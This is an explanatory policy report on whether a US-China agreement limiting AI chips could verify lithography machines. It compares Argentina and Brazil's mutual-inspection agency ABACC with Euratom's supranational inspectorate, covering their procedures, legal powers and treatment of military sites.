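# Mutual inspection or a supranational inspectorate for verifying lithography machines in the United States and China

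## What would be inspected, and what are the two designs?

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, much as a slide projector throws a picture onto a wall, but it shrinks the image instead of enlarging it. Every advanced chip, including those that train and run artificial intelligence, passes through such machines dozens of times. Very few companies can build them. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI chips, or only to tell each other how many they could make, the machines would be a natural thing for inspectors to count.

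Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, records, seals and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. They offer two working models. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In the European Union, the European Commission inspects sites in the member states under its own legal authority, which comes from the treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Both systems have run for decades, but neither was designed for two rival superpowers.

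### The machines

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes how EUV machines work. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Almost every known material, including glass, absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. One machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, ships them, and the Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019.

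Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, which ordinary lenses can focus. The better ones hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a method called immersion. The longer wavelength draws coarser lines, but a chipmaker can get round that by exposing the same layer two, three or four times. This method, called multi-patterning, is slow and wasteful but works. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines (the figure is the name of a chip generation, and smaller means newer). SMIC is now developing a 5-nanometre process. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that it costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the big Taiwanese manufacturer, and that as few as one chip in five is usable.

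China has no EUV machines from ASML, so a limit on EUV alone would constrain the United States but have almost no effect on China today. To constrain Chinese AI chips, the limit would also have to cover immersion DUV machines, of which China has several hundred. ASML accounts for 90 percent of immersion DUV shipments as well.

### Why count machines and not chips

Lithography machines are hard to hide, and probably harder to keep running in secret. They number in the hundreds, fill a good part of a room, and need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's own engineers often carry out on site. By contrast, AI accelerators, which are processor packages built for AI work, can be smuggled in a suitcase, and Huawei, SMIC's main customer, reportedly shipped 800,000 of them in 2025.

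Fedasiuk and Torres call lithography tools "an optimal choke point". They are thinking of export controls, and they propose no inspections: they want tighter limits on sales to China and an end to ASML's servicing of the more capable machines already there. But the concentration that makes the machines easy to withhold also makes them easy to count. (An end to servicing would, incidentally, remove the outsiders who see China's machines most often.)

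Counting the machines still leaves gaps. Most of Huawei's 2025 accelerators used wafers that TSMC had made and that reached China before US sanctions took effect, so inspectors in Chinese plants would not have seen them being made. The gap is larger on the American side, because much of the capacity that American AI companies depend on is in Taiwan and South Korea. An inspectorate with access only to sites in the United States and China would see most of China's chipmaking but only a fraction of America's supply. A count of machines also doesn't show how many AI chips they produce, because an immersion machine can print chips for phones as readily as for data centres.

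### What the inspectors would have to do

The jobs are much the same whoever employs the inspectors, and they come in a fairly fixed order.

1. Receive a declared inventory. Each government hands over a list of the machines on its territory, with maker, model, serial number and location. The agreement has to define which machines belong on the list, and the purpose stated by the buyer is a poor guide: SMIC has tested a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on 7-nanometre work. For export controls, Fedasiuk and Torres would go by things an engineer can measure, such as wavelength, lens aperture, immersion, and how accurately the machine lines up one layer on the last. The same thresholds would do for a declaration. ASML's sales records would provide a cross-check, if the Dutch agreed to share them. The company shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres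 reckon that close to 90 went to China, so a Chinese list with 40 machines from that year would raise questions. Machines that Chinese firms build for themselves would not appear in ASML's books at all.

2. Confirm each machine's identity and location. Somebody has to walk up to the machine, read the plate and compare it with the list. The plate is not enough, since owners upgrade machines after delivery, and inspectors would also need to check the configuration.

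3. Check use or idleness. An idle machine is the easy case, because a seal or a power meter would go a long way. A running one is harder. The immersion models most common in China's recent purchases expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour, which comes to about 2.4 million passes a year at the lower speed without a pause. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV machine has to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones. An exposure counter would therefore put a ceiling on how many advanced wafers a plant could have made. It would not show whether they carried AI processors or phone chips. For that, inspectors would need to see the patterns, and those are among a chip company's most valuable secrets.

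4. Follow transfers and scrapping. Plants sell machines, move them and break them up. Fedasiuk and Torres regard smuggling in pieces as a real risk for export controls, though they add that assembling a machine from separate components is much harder than buying one whole. A machine that its owner has scrapped on paper may be a crate of spare parts somewhere else, so inspectors would want to watch the dismantling.

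5. Resolve anomalies. An anomaly is a discrepancy or refusal that prevents inspectors from confirming a declaration: a missing serial number, a broken seal, a door that stays locked. Most will have dull explanations. When the explanation does not satisfy, someone must decide whether to order another visit or to find that a country has broken the agreement.

Technicians could handle the lists, visits, meters and transfer records under almost any institutional design. The choice between the ABACC and Euratom models matters most when an anomaly goes unresolved, because it calls for a decision that the inspected country may not want.

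### The two designs

Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC in 1991 on cross-inspection, in which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites on the agency's behalf. In each country a national authority, the domestic regulator, acts as an intermediary between the inspectors and the company that operates the site. The two countries are equally represented in the agency's governing bodies, so it can do little that either government firmly opposes. A lithography version would send American inspectors into SMIC's plants in Shanghai and Chinese inspectors into Intel's in Arizona. Its main attraction is that each government would hear from its own nationals what is in the other country's plants.

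Euratom has a supranational inspectorate, meaning one whose legal powers bind states and companies directly, without new consent for each act. The founding members gave the Commission those powers by treaty in 1957, and a company that runs a nuclear site must give the Commission itself access to its records and premises. A lithography version would be a standing body whose inspectors could enter a plant in Shanghai or Arizona under a law that both countries had accepted in advance. The Commission can turn to European courts and a shared body of law when someone refuses, but the United States and China have no equivalent between them.

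The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which applies nuclear safeguards worldwide, also inspects in both regions, so neither model works alone today.

### Nationality, employer and legal authority

An inspector has a nationality, an employer, and a legal basis for entering a site. Inspection bodies combine these in several ways, so the labels "joint" for ABACC and "supranational" for Euratom are not opposites.

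| Arrangement | Inspectors' nationality | Who they work for | Source of legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | The other country | A joint agency, for the length of a mission | Agreement between the two states |
| US-Soviet inspections under the 1987 missile treaty | The other country | Their own government | Agreement between the two states |
| Euratom | Many member states | The European Commission | Treaty and laws that bind operators directly |
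| An imagined neutral inspectorate | Third countries only | A new international body | Law that binds operators directly in both countries |

"Jointly staffed" means that one organisation employs nationals of both countries, whatever its legal powers. ABACC is jointly staffed, and so is the Commission for any two EU members whose nationals it employs, but only the Commission is supranational. The American teams at Soviet missile sites were neither jointly staffed nor supranational. They crossed the border, as ABACC's inspectors do, but worked for the US government. The neutral inspectorate in the last row does not exist but is logically possible, and it would be supranational even if it employed no Americans or Chinese.

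A US-China agency could therefore employ Americans and Chinese on a single staff and still have to ask Beijing or Washington for permission before every visit. An agreement to create a "joint inspectorate" settles who the inspectors are, but not what they may do when a plant manager refuses a request.

### Where US-China diplomacy stands in December 2026

None of the AI commitments that the two governments have published includes inspections. The choice between mutual inspection of chip machines, modeled on ABACC, and a supranational inspectorate, modeled on Euratom, is therefore about how to design an agreement that does not exist.

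Official talks on AI between the two countries are recent and limited. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold them when they met in Beijing in May. The first exchange took place during trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with another round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts saw some value in the working groups.

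The two governments use different names for the subject. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The mismatch is probably harmless for an emergency line, but an inventory of machines could not work with it, because inspectors need one definition of what they are counting.

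Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship and says Xi called for AI to be kept under human control. It does not mention a round of the AI dialogue or any form of checking. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how that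 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

But Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), and the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips the same week. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still unfinished, according to AsiaOne.

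An older precedent shows how far inspections would go beyond anything the two countries have tried. Their governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution essay, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) admire the Lima statement because neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government thought the policy wise for its own reasons and said so. Unlike that kind of promise, a ceiling on lithography machines needs inspectors, since each country would gain by keeping a few extra machines while the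 other complied.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice, without bargaining or anything resembling arms control. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, disagrees and wants the talks to aim for some constraints on both countries' AI. Like them, he would keep export controls, the subject closest to lithography, out of the talks.

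## How does ABACC let Argentina and Brazil inspect each other?

The technicians who designed the system in 1990 expected Brazil's nuclear commission to inspect Argentina and Argentina's to inspect Brazil, without a joint agency. Marco Marzo recalled in *ABACC*, a talk he gave in Israel in the mid-1990s, that they drew up common rules for nuclear material on that assumption. The joint agency created later was first meant to be quite similar to Euratom, but the two governments ended up with something different.

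Marzo, a Brazilian, was then one of ABACC's two planning officers, and he headed the agency in 2024. He was well placed to know its procedures but is hardly neutral, and some of the procedures he described may have changed in the thirty years since.

Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other slightly before ABACC existed. They agreed to the inspections in a joint declaration at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. In January 1991 they exchanged lists of nuclear sites and inventories of material, and inspectors began making improvised visits without a treaty. The treaty followed on 18 July 1991 and took effect that December, after both congresses approved it. Washington and Beijing could likewise exchange lists of lithography machines and make a few trial visits before negotiating over an institution.

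### The Commission and the Secretariat

The IAEA circulated the treaty as document INFCIRC/395, under a title that begins *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*. The treaty gave ABACC two organs.

The Commission governs ABACC. Each country names two of its four members, and there is no fifth member to break a tie. Marzo said the treaty doesn't specify the members' backgrounds, but both governments settled on one diplomat from the foreign ministry and one senior official from the national nuclear authority. ABACC's published list of members still follows that pattern. The Commission sets the guidelines for the agency's work, appoints the inspectors, and must tell both governments about any anomaly.

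The Secretariat does the daily work from Rio de Janeiro. In 2024 it had twelve professional staff, six from each country, and eleven administrative and support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Each of the four technical departments (operations, accounting, technical support, and planning and evaluation) has one Argentine officer and one Brazilian. The two most senior officials, the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary, swap titles every year. Agustín Arbor González signed ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) as Secretary, and Marzo signed the one for 2024.

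Besides being fair, the pairing means that an Argentine also sees whatever the accounting department learns about a Brazilian plant, so neither government has to rely on the other's summary. The exception is surprise inspections, when the agency deliberately keeps one member of the pair uninformed.

### The national authorities

Marzo considered the national level the main difference from Euratom, whose inspectors deal directly with the plant operator. Argentina's national authority is the Autoridad Regulatoria Nuclear (ARN). Brazil's has been the Comissão Nacional de Energia Nuclear (CNEN), though the country now also has a separate safety authority, the ANSN. Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação* reported that the ANSN was signing cooperation agreements with foreign regulators by September 2026.

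A fuel plant in Brazil keeps accounts of the nuclear material it receives, processes and ships. It reports to the Brazilian authority, which reports to ABACC. ABACC processed 579 such reports from the two countries in 2024. A manual for each type of plant sets out how the operator deals with the authority and how the authority deals with ABACC. The national authorities also license the plants, carry out their own inspections, and send an inspector to accompany ABACC's.

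With the IAEA on top, this makes four levels. "That's complicated, because there are so many interfaces", Marzo told his audience. "But it works."

The arrangement gives each national authority a lot of influence. The authority passes on the figures that ABACC checks, and one of its senior officials helps govern ABACC. In a lithography agency built the same way, SMIC's machine records would reach the inspectors through a Chinese ministry and Intel's through an American department. Companies might well prefer that, since their own government would see any sensitive request first. But it would also give each government a chance to alter the records before foreign inspectors read them, so the inspectors would have to rely more on physical visits.

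### One inspection from start to finish

ABACC's planning department schedules inspections in an annual plan. How often it schedules a plant, such as Brazil's nuclear fuel factory at Resende, depends on written criteria, including how much nuclear material the plant holds and of what type, its strategic importance, its links to other plants in the country, and how good the operator's own measurements are. Marzo preferred this to the IAEA's standard rules, which he thought so broad that the IAEA could inspect about as often as it liked. Two equal partners have a reason to want fixed criteria, because neither can then accuse the other of ordering extra visits out of spite.

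Each government proposes inspectors, and the Commission approves a list, which in 2024 held 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. The Secretariat then picks the team for each mission from that list. Because this factory is in Brazil, the Secretariat picks Argentines. A government can therefore decide who is on its half of the list, but not who goes to a particular plant.

The inspectors work in their own country's nuclear sector and are not permanent ABACC staff. ABACC calls them up for a mission, and they count as its officers until the mission ends. In 2024 it called up 28 of the Argentines and 27 of the Brazilians, just over half the list.

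ABACC tries to send two inspectors with different backgrounds. One is a safeguards specialist, who concentrates on the books and the measurements. The other has worked in the same kind of plant, in this case a fuel factory, and checks the building and equipment for undeclared changes that the specialist could miss, such as an extra pipe.

The same pairing would make sense in a chip plant, where a lithography engineer would quickly notice an upgraded machine. But it would be much harder to accept, because that engineer could also learn a good deal about how the plant gets its results. Intel and SMIC have far more to lose from that than the state nuclear programmes of Argentina and Brazil, which had already started to cooperate.

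At the factory, the inspectors compare the operator's books with the reports ABACC received through the national authority. They measure the material with portable instruments, check the seals and cameras, and take samples. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 such measurements and applied 1,265 seals across both countries. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at the two countries' sites.

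In the 1990s, before a metal seal left Rio, staff put a unique mark inside it and photographed the mark. After an inspector removed the seal from a container, staff cut it open and compared the mark with the photograph. Anyone who wanted to replace a broken seal with a copy undetected would have had to reproduce a mark they had never seen.

ABACC also sends samples from each country's plants to laboratories in the other country. It had no laboratories of its own, so it used four or five in each country. Marzo described the shipping as complicated and expensive, but it means that chemists never certify their own country's uranium. The laboratories analysed 49 samples of nuclear material in 2024, measuring the uranium content and the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for bombs. The inspectors took another 56 samples to look for stray uranium particles.

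The inspectors make a first evaluation at the plant. "We don't want robot inspectors, who only fill out the forms", Marzo said. Headquarters then checks that the material that came in, minus what went out, matches what is there, and that any material shipped between plants arrived in full. If everything fits, the Secretariat uses the results in its yearly finding on whether both countries have kept to the treaty. An unresolved anomaly goes to the Commission and then to the governments, and in one case Marzo described, it took a president's order to settle it. IAEA inspectors usually take part in the same visits but reach their own conclusions.

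### A surprise visit to the navy

Surprise inspections matter most at places like Brazil's centrifuge enrichment plant near Iperó, about 100 kilometres from São Paulo, because centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or, run for longer, material for a weapon. The plant is on a navy base, with other installations and military secrets around it.

ABACC started unannounced inspections at the plant in early 1995, under an agreement with its operator and the Brazilian nuclear commission. Marzo explained the steps when an audience member asked who makes the decision.

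Marzo's Argentine counterpart in the planning department, a Mr Biaggio, would tell him that he planned to hold an unannounced inspection within the next four weeks. Biaggio then organised it, and Marzo heard no more until it was over. Marzo explained that, as a Brazilian, he didn't need to know the exact day. The team at that time was one Argentine inspector and one Argentine officer from ABACC's staff. They spent a day travelling to Rio and half a day preparing, then flew to São Paulo and drove about an hour to the base.

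The inspectors announced themselves at the gate and showed their passports, and the operator checked their names against a list of authorised inspectors. He could delay them for two hours at most. Someone from the national authority joined the inspection if they arrived in time, but otherwise it went ahead without them. The whole process took ABACC about three days, but the operator had only two hours' warning.

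The last rule is probably the most important. The national authority has a right to attend an inspection, but it can't stop one by staying away.

The surprise could still be spoiled. Marzo did know that a visit was coming within the month and had to keep that from his own country, as he promised to do. Argentine inspectors passing through Rio might also tip somebody off, though such arrivals are routine. In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, a statement at a UN meeting in New York, Marzo (2025) put the average at three to four ABACC inspectors on mission every day, and his figures for 1995 give about four. Two more would hardly have stood out in either year.

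Marzo mentioned that Argentines don't need a visa to enter Brazil. An American inspector making a surprise visit to a plant in Shanghai would normally need one, as would a Chinese inspector going to Arizona. Each visa application would reveal the planned visit unless the inspectors held long-term visas or already lived in the country. Within the two-hour limit, nobody could dismantle and remove a scanner, but a plant would have plenty of time to stop a production run and put away the patterns that show what it was printing.

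### Military sites, and where the right of access ends

The treaty covers the navy plant because it covers all nuclear material and all nuclear activities in both countries, whoever runs them. Marzo stressed that the phrase "exclusively for peaceful purposes" does not bar the armed forces from nuclear work. The treaty prohibits nuclear weapons, but a navy may work with uranium for other purposes as long as ABACC can check the material. He admitted that military rank and secrecy caused many practical difficulties.

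ABACC's rules apply to nuclear material regardless of who owns the building it is in. This is a useful precedent for lithography, because a list of machines would be of little use if either side could move one to a military site and stop declaring it. An agreement on lithography machines could also apply regardless of who owns the building, although the American and Chinese armed forces have much more to hide than Brazil's navy did in 1995.

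The treaty covers places without nuclear material in much less detail. Argentina had stopped building a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel. Because construction had ended and the plant held no nuclear material, Argentina did not have to tell ABACC anything about it. ABACC asked to see it anyway, the Argentine authority agreed, and the inspectors found it partly dismantled. Marzo took this as evidence that two neighbours will give each other access that an international body would struggle to get.

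When asked whether ABACC could follow up a suspicious press report, he said he could not name an article in the agreement that gave it the right. He was sure he would still get access if he had a good reason, because a refusal could become "a very big political problem". He also thought a secret programme unlikely because the nuclear community in the two countries was so small that almost everyone with the relevant skills worked for ABACC as an inspector or adviser.

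Neither of these informal supports seems likely to work between the United States and China. The chip industry is far too big for everyone to know each other, and a refusal that would embarrass friendly governments like Argentina's and Brazil's might be popular at home in the United States or China. A machine that a Chinese firm builds for its own use in an undeclared workshop would be the equivalent of the plant near Buenos Aires, and inspectors would need a written right to visit it.

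### How much inspecting ABACC does

Marzo gave figures up to 1995. ABACC's *Relatório Anual 2021* and its report for 2024 show how the workload has changed. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

| | 1995 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on the list | about 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Nuclear sites under safeguards | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| Inspections | 139 | 107 | 112 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 5 | 62 | 61 |
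| Inspector-days at the sites | 683 | – | 543 |
| Inspector-days with preparation and reports | 1,489 | 1,136 | about 1,210 |

The 1995 column covers an unusually busy period. The agreement that brought in the IAEA had taken effect in March 1994, and inspectors spent the following year verifying the two countries' initial declarations. In 1992, its first year of inspections, ABACC carried out only 11, with 28 inspector-days at the sites. A lithography inspectorate should probably expect the same slow start and early peak, because checking the first inventory is more work than keeping it up to date.

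Less than half of ABACC's inspection work is done at the sites. In 1995, ABACC paid for roughly 2.2 days of work for every day its inspectors spent at a plant. The ratio was about the same in 2024, if the figure it now publishes as "availability" counts the same things.

Argentina and Brazil have equal seats on the Commission, but ABACC inspected Brazil more heavily in 2024. Argentina has 50 of the 75 sites, yet Brazil accounted for 387 of the 543 inspector-days and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. One reason is that Brazil has three enrichment plants and Argentina has two. Another is that the operator of Brazil's Angra 2 power station spent April to September moving used fuel into dry storage, and ABACC had inspectors there almost continuously. This helped raise the year's inspection effort by 40 or 60 percent (ABACC's report gives both figures). Lithography inspectors would face a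 similar surge in work whenever a company moved or scrapped a large number of machines.

ABACC's inspections have kept a steady pace over the longer run, reaching 1,000 in 2000, 2,000 in 2009 and 3,000 in 2018, according to the timeline in ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*. Marzo put the total by April 2025 at more than 3,500, including more than 350 unannounced inspections.

ABACC is cheap to run. Its annual budget in the mid-1990s was $3.5 million, which covered the inspectors' travel and daily allowances but not their salaries, which the two governments pay. The US Department of Energy had also given $400,000 for surveillance equipment, where Marzo admitted ABACC was weak. ABACC's 2024 report does not include a budget, but even doubled for inflation, the old figure is less than 5 percent of the price of one EUV machine.

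### When the presidents fell out

Marzo admitted in the 1990s that he could not tell how the system would work if relations between the two countries worsened. The closest thing to a recent test came after Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023 and was openly at odds with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The inspections went on as usual. ABACC carried out its whole plan for 2024, including the unannounced visits, and found that both countries had complied with the treaty. It made 112 inspections that year, slightly more than the 107 it made in 2021, when neither man was president. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA supervise the system through a committee, which met in Brasília in September 2024. It met again in 2025, with an Argentine delegation from the ARN and Milei's foreign ministry, according to ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité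 de Enlace* (2025).

This is mildly encouraging, but the evidence for 2024 comes from ABACC itself, and an agency can complete its annual plan despite delays and arguments that never appear in its annual report. The year was also a gentle test of the system, because although Milei and Lula disliked each other's politics, neither had much reason to think the other was building a bomb, and the officials who run the system had by then worked together for more than thirty years.

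## How does the European Commission inspect nuclear sites in Euratom's member states?

A German fuel factory reports its uranium directly to the European Commission, whose safeguards directorate is based in Luxembourg. In Argentina and Brazil, such reports go through a national authority. Södersten (2019) compared four countries for the Swedish nuclear regulator in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* and found that neither Germany nor Spain has a separate safeguards authority. Euratom's rules do not require one, but Sweden and Finland chose to keep theirs when they joined.

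The six founding members had practical reasons for accepting a common inspectorate in 1957. They wanted to make sure that Germany could not build a bomb in secret. They also wanted nuclear material from the United States, then the largest supplier, which wanted to trace its exports and keep them in civilian use. American agreements with individual countries usually gave the United States the right to send its own inspectors, and the six could avoid this by setting up a European system. No outside supplier has similar leverage over both the United States and China, though the Dutch, through ASML, probably come closest.

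### What companies have to declare

The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) covers safeguards in only nine articles, 77 to 85. Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its owner has declared, and that Euratom keeps its safeguards promises to foreign partners. Nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, have nuclear cooperation agreements with Euratom.

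The Euratom treaty does not prohibit nuclear weapons. The Commission compares what a company does with what the company said it would do, so an openly declared use is not a diversion. An agreement on lithography machines could work the same way if the two countries wanted only to check declarations. A plant would state that a machine prints phone chips, and inspectors would check that it does. A ceiling on the number of machines would need a further rule, and Article 77 of the treaty has no equivalent.

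Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must send the Commission its basic technical characteristics. Plants that chemically process used fuel also need the Commission's approval for their technique. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, notes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the IAEA has no such power over operators. A chip inspectorate with the same power could decide whether SMIC may use multi-patterning. Beijing seems very unlikely to agree to that, as does Washington to the equivalent for Intel.

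Article 79 obliges operators to keep records that account for all their nuclear material, including material in transport, and to show these records to the Commission. Operators must also tell their own government what they have sent to the Commission. In practice, reports can go through a national body, as they did when Britain was a member and its operators reported through the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator. The legal obligation still fell on the operators, and the Commission could enforce it against them.

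The Commission also writes a set of rules for each site, after consulting the operator and the state. These rules take the form of a decision addressed to the company. (Article 80 would let the Commission order companies to put surplus plutonium or enriched uranium into a store it can supervise, but Södersten notes that nobody applies it.)

### The 2025 regulation

Under the treaty, the Commission sets the details of record-keeping in a regulation, which the Council must approve. The Council is made up of ministers from the member governments, so the Commission can't add to the reporting rules without their approval. The first such rules date from 1959. The latest, Regulation 2025/974, replaced a 2005 regulation and has applied since 6 July 2025.

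The Commission finished an evaluation of the old rules in 2022 and concluded that they worked but were becoming outdated. It heard from 85 operators and 23 national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023). It sent its draft to the Council in December 2023. The governments reached agreement in June 2024, the Council formally approved the text on 18 February 2025, and the Commission adopted it on 26 May.

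The changes took about a year and a half, even though the Commission called them limited. The European Parliament had no vote, and the Commission held no open public consultation because the subject was sensitive and highly technical. Södersten wrote that the makers of the 2005 regulation had shielded it from political discussion. Avoiding that discussion probably helped the inspectors, but a US Congress that wanted to know what American chipmakers had to hand over would be less willing to accept this approach.

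The new regulation eases reporting for users of small amounts of material and requires more electronic reporting (European Commission, 2025). It adds forms for deep waste repositories and new types of reactor. It also introduces "safeguards by design", which requires the owners of certain complex installations to supply technical details early enough to plan for inspection before construction starts. The same idea would suit chip plants, because it is much easier to leave room for a camera or a power meter before the machines arrive.

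Some of the less prominent rules would be just as useful for lithography. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) covers changes to an installation, exports, carriers, temporary storage, and loss or delay in transit. A scanner stored in a warehouse between two plants could easily be left off an inventory. But Euratom went twenty years between regulations, and a definition of an advanced lithography machine would go out of date much sooner.

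### Getting through the gate

Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the material, as far as their task requires. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but it doesn't need the state's agreement. That consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The state may send an escort, who must not delay or obstruct the inspectors.

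The Commission can inspect without suspecting wrongdoing. Södersten contrasts this with EU competition law, under which the Commission investigates suspected infringements. The Commission's authority also covers nuclear operators that the state owns outright, which would matter in China.

The treaty doesn't mention advance notice, so the Commission may inspect unannounced. In practice it usually announces inspections, partly because diverting fuel from a power reactor is technically difficult, so operators generally know the date and plan their work around it. The Commission carried out 82 inspections with no notice or at most 48 hours' notice in 2020 and 62 in 2021, according to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, and some of them were at the IAEA's request.

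If someone blocks an inspection, the Commission asks the EU's Court of Justice to order access, and the Court's President must rule within three days. If that is too slow, the Commission can issue a written order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The member state's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get access.

The Commission has no police, so even a supranational inspectorate depends on the host country's officials to let its inspectors in. In a lithography version, a judge might order access to a plant in Shanghai, but Chinese police would have to enforce the order. Even if the court ruled within three days, the plant could use that time to alter a machine's exposure logs.

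ABACC tries to send inspectors across a border, but Euratom's inspectors may work in their own countries, which has contributed to the charge that Euratom inspects itself. Mildenstein writes that they may inspect only in their own countries, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 81, which lets the Commission send inspectors into the member states and does not mention nationality. According to Södersten, the Commission can assign inspectors to their home countries but the IAEA cannot. Some members valued these assignments during the Cold War because they did not want Soviet inspectors from the IAEA in their plants.

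In 2014 the Commission had 161 inspectors, who carried out 1,234 inspections, down from roughly 200 inspectors and 2,000 inspections a year in the early 2000s. The EU had 128 power reactors in early 2016, along with fuel plants, laboratories and storage sites. Some 220 of the 2014 inspections were in Britain, at more than 100 facilities and other holders of nuclear material. Britain has since left Euratom, so today's totals are probably lower still.

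The British inspections took about 1,000 person-days, an average of four and a half each. ABACC's average in 2024 was just under five. The two systems differ much more in law than in the time inspectors spend at a plant. How often Euratom's inspectors visited depended on the site. They were at Sellafield, Britain's big reprocessing site, in three weeks out of four and visited enrichment plants monthly, but went to some places with little material only once every several years.

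### What the states gave up and what they kept

The Court of Justice held in 1978 that safeguards are no longer a matter of national sovereignty. The regulation binds companies directly, without any national law. A company that objects to a Commission decision can challenge it in the Court, but its government can't cancel the decision. ABACC has no comparable court, and anomalies it can't resolve go to the governments of Argentina and Brazil.

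Governments keep more influence than the word "supranational" suggests. They approve the regulation, have the right to be consulted and to have inspectors escorted, and have a say in the heaviest management sanction. Their officials also enforce the Court's orders. Governments can also leave, as Britain did when it withdrew from Euratom together with the EU in January 2020. The existing rules stopped applying there at the end of that year. Nobody could have kept the inspectors in British plants against the government's will, and a US-China treaty would have the same limit however much power it gave its inspectors.

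### Military material

Article 84 forbids the Commission to discriminate between materials according to their intended use. However, it exempts defence material from safeguards while it is being specially processed for defence, and once it has been moved to a military establishment after that processing. On a narrow reading of this exemption, uranium meant for a warhead stays under safeguards until the processing starts.

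In April 2005 the Court went much further and ruled that the Euratom Treaty does not apply to military installations, as Agence Europe (2005) reported. It sided with Britain, which had refused to give the Commission information about radioactive waste from Jason, a reactor it was dismantling at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. A case about repairs in Gibraltar to HMS Tireless, a British nuclear submarine, failed for the same reason in March 2006. Södersten concludes that the specific exemption in Article 84 seems to have lost its significance, because none of the treaty now applies to the military.

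France is now the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the 2025 regulation has a separate chapter for "the nuclear-weapon Member State". The Commission still inspects France's civil material, which France is not required to put under IAEA safeguards. In the other member states, all nuclear material is subject to Euratom safeguards.

Plants that do both civil and military work need special arrangements. Sellafield reprocessed fuel for both purposes, and the British government and the Commission agreed how it would be inspected in a series of informal working documents. When an MP asked to see the agreement in 1986, the energy secretary, Peter Walker, refused, saying that Euratom did not usually publish such details (Hansard, 1986). As rivals, the United States and China could hardly rely on informal documents for something so sensitive.

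Copying Euratom's military exclusion would weaken inspections more in chipmaking than it has in Euratom, because the same scanner can print processors for a commercial data centre and for an army. A rule like ABACC's, which covers uranium even on a naval base, would leave a much smaller gap.

### The uranium that flew to Seattle

Article 83 lets the Commission punish companies directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. Euratom formally owns the fissile material in the EU and companies have the right to use it, so taking it is legally less unusual than seizing a company's own property. Chipmakers would be unlikely to accept a similar arrangement for machines costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

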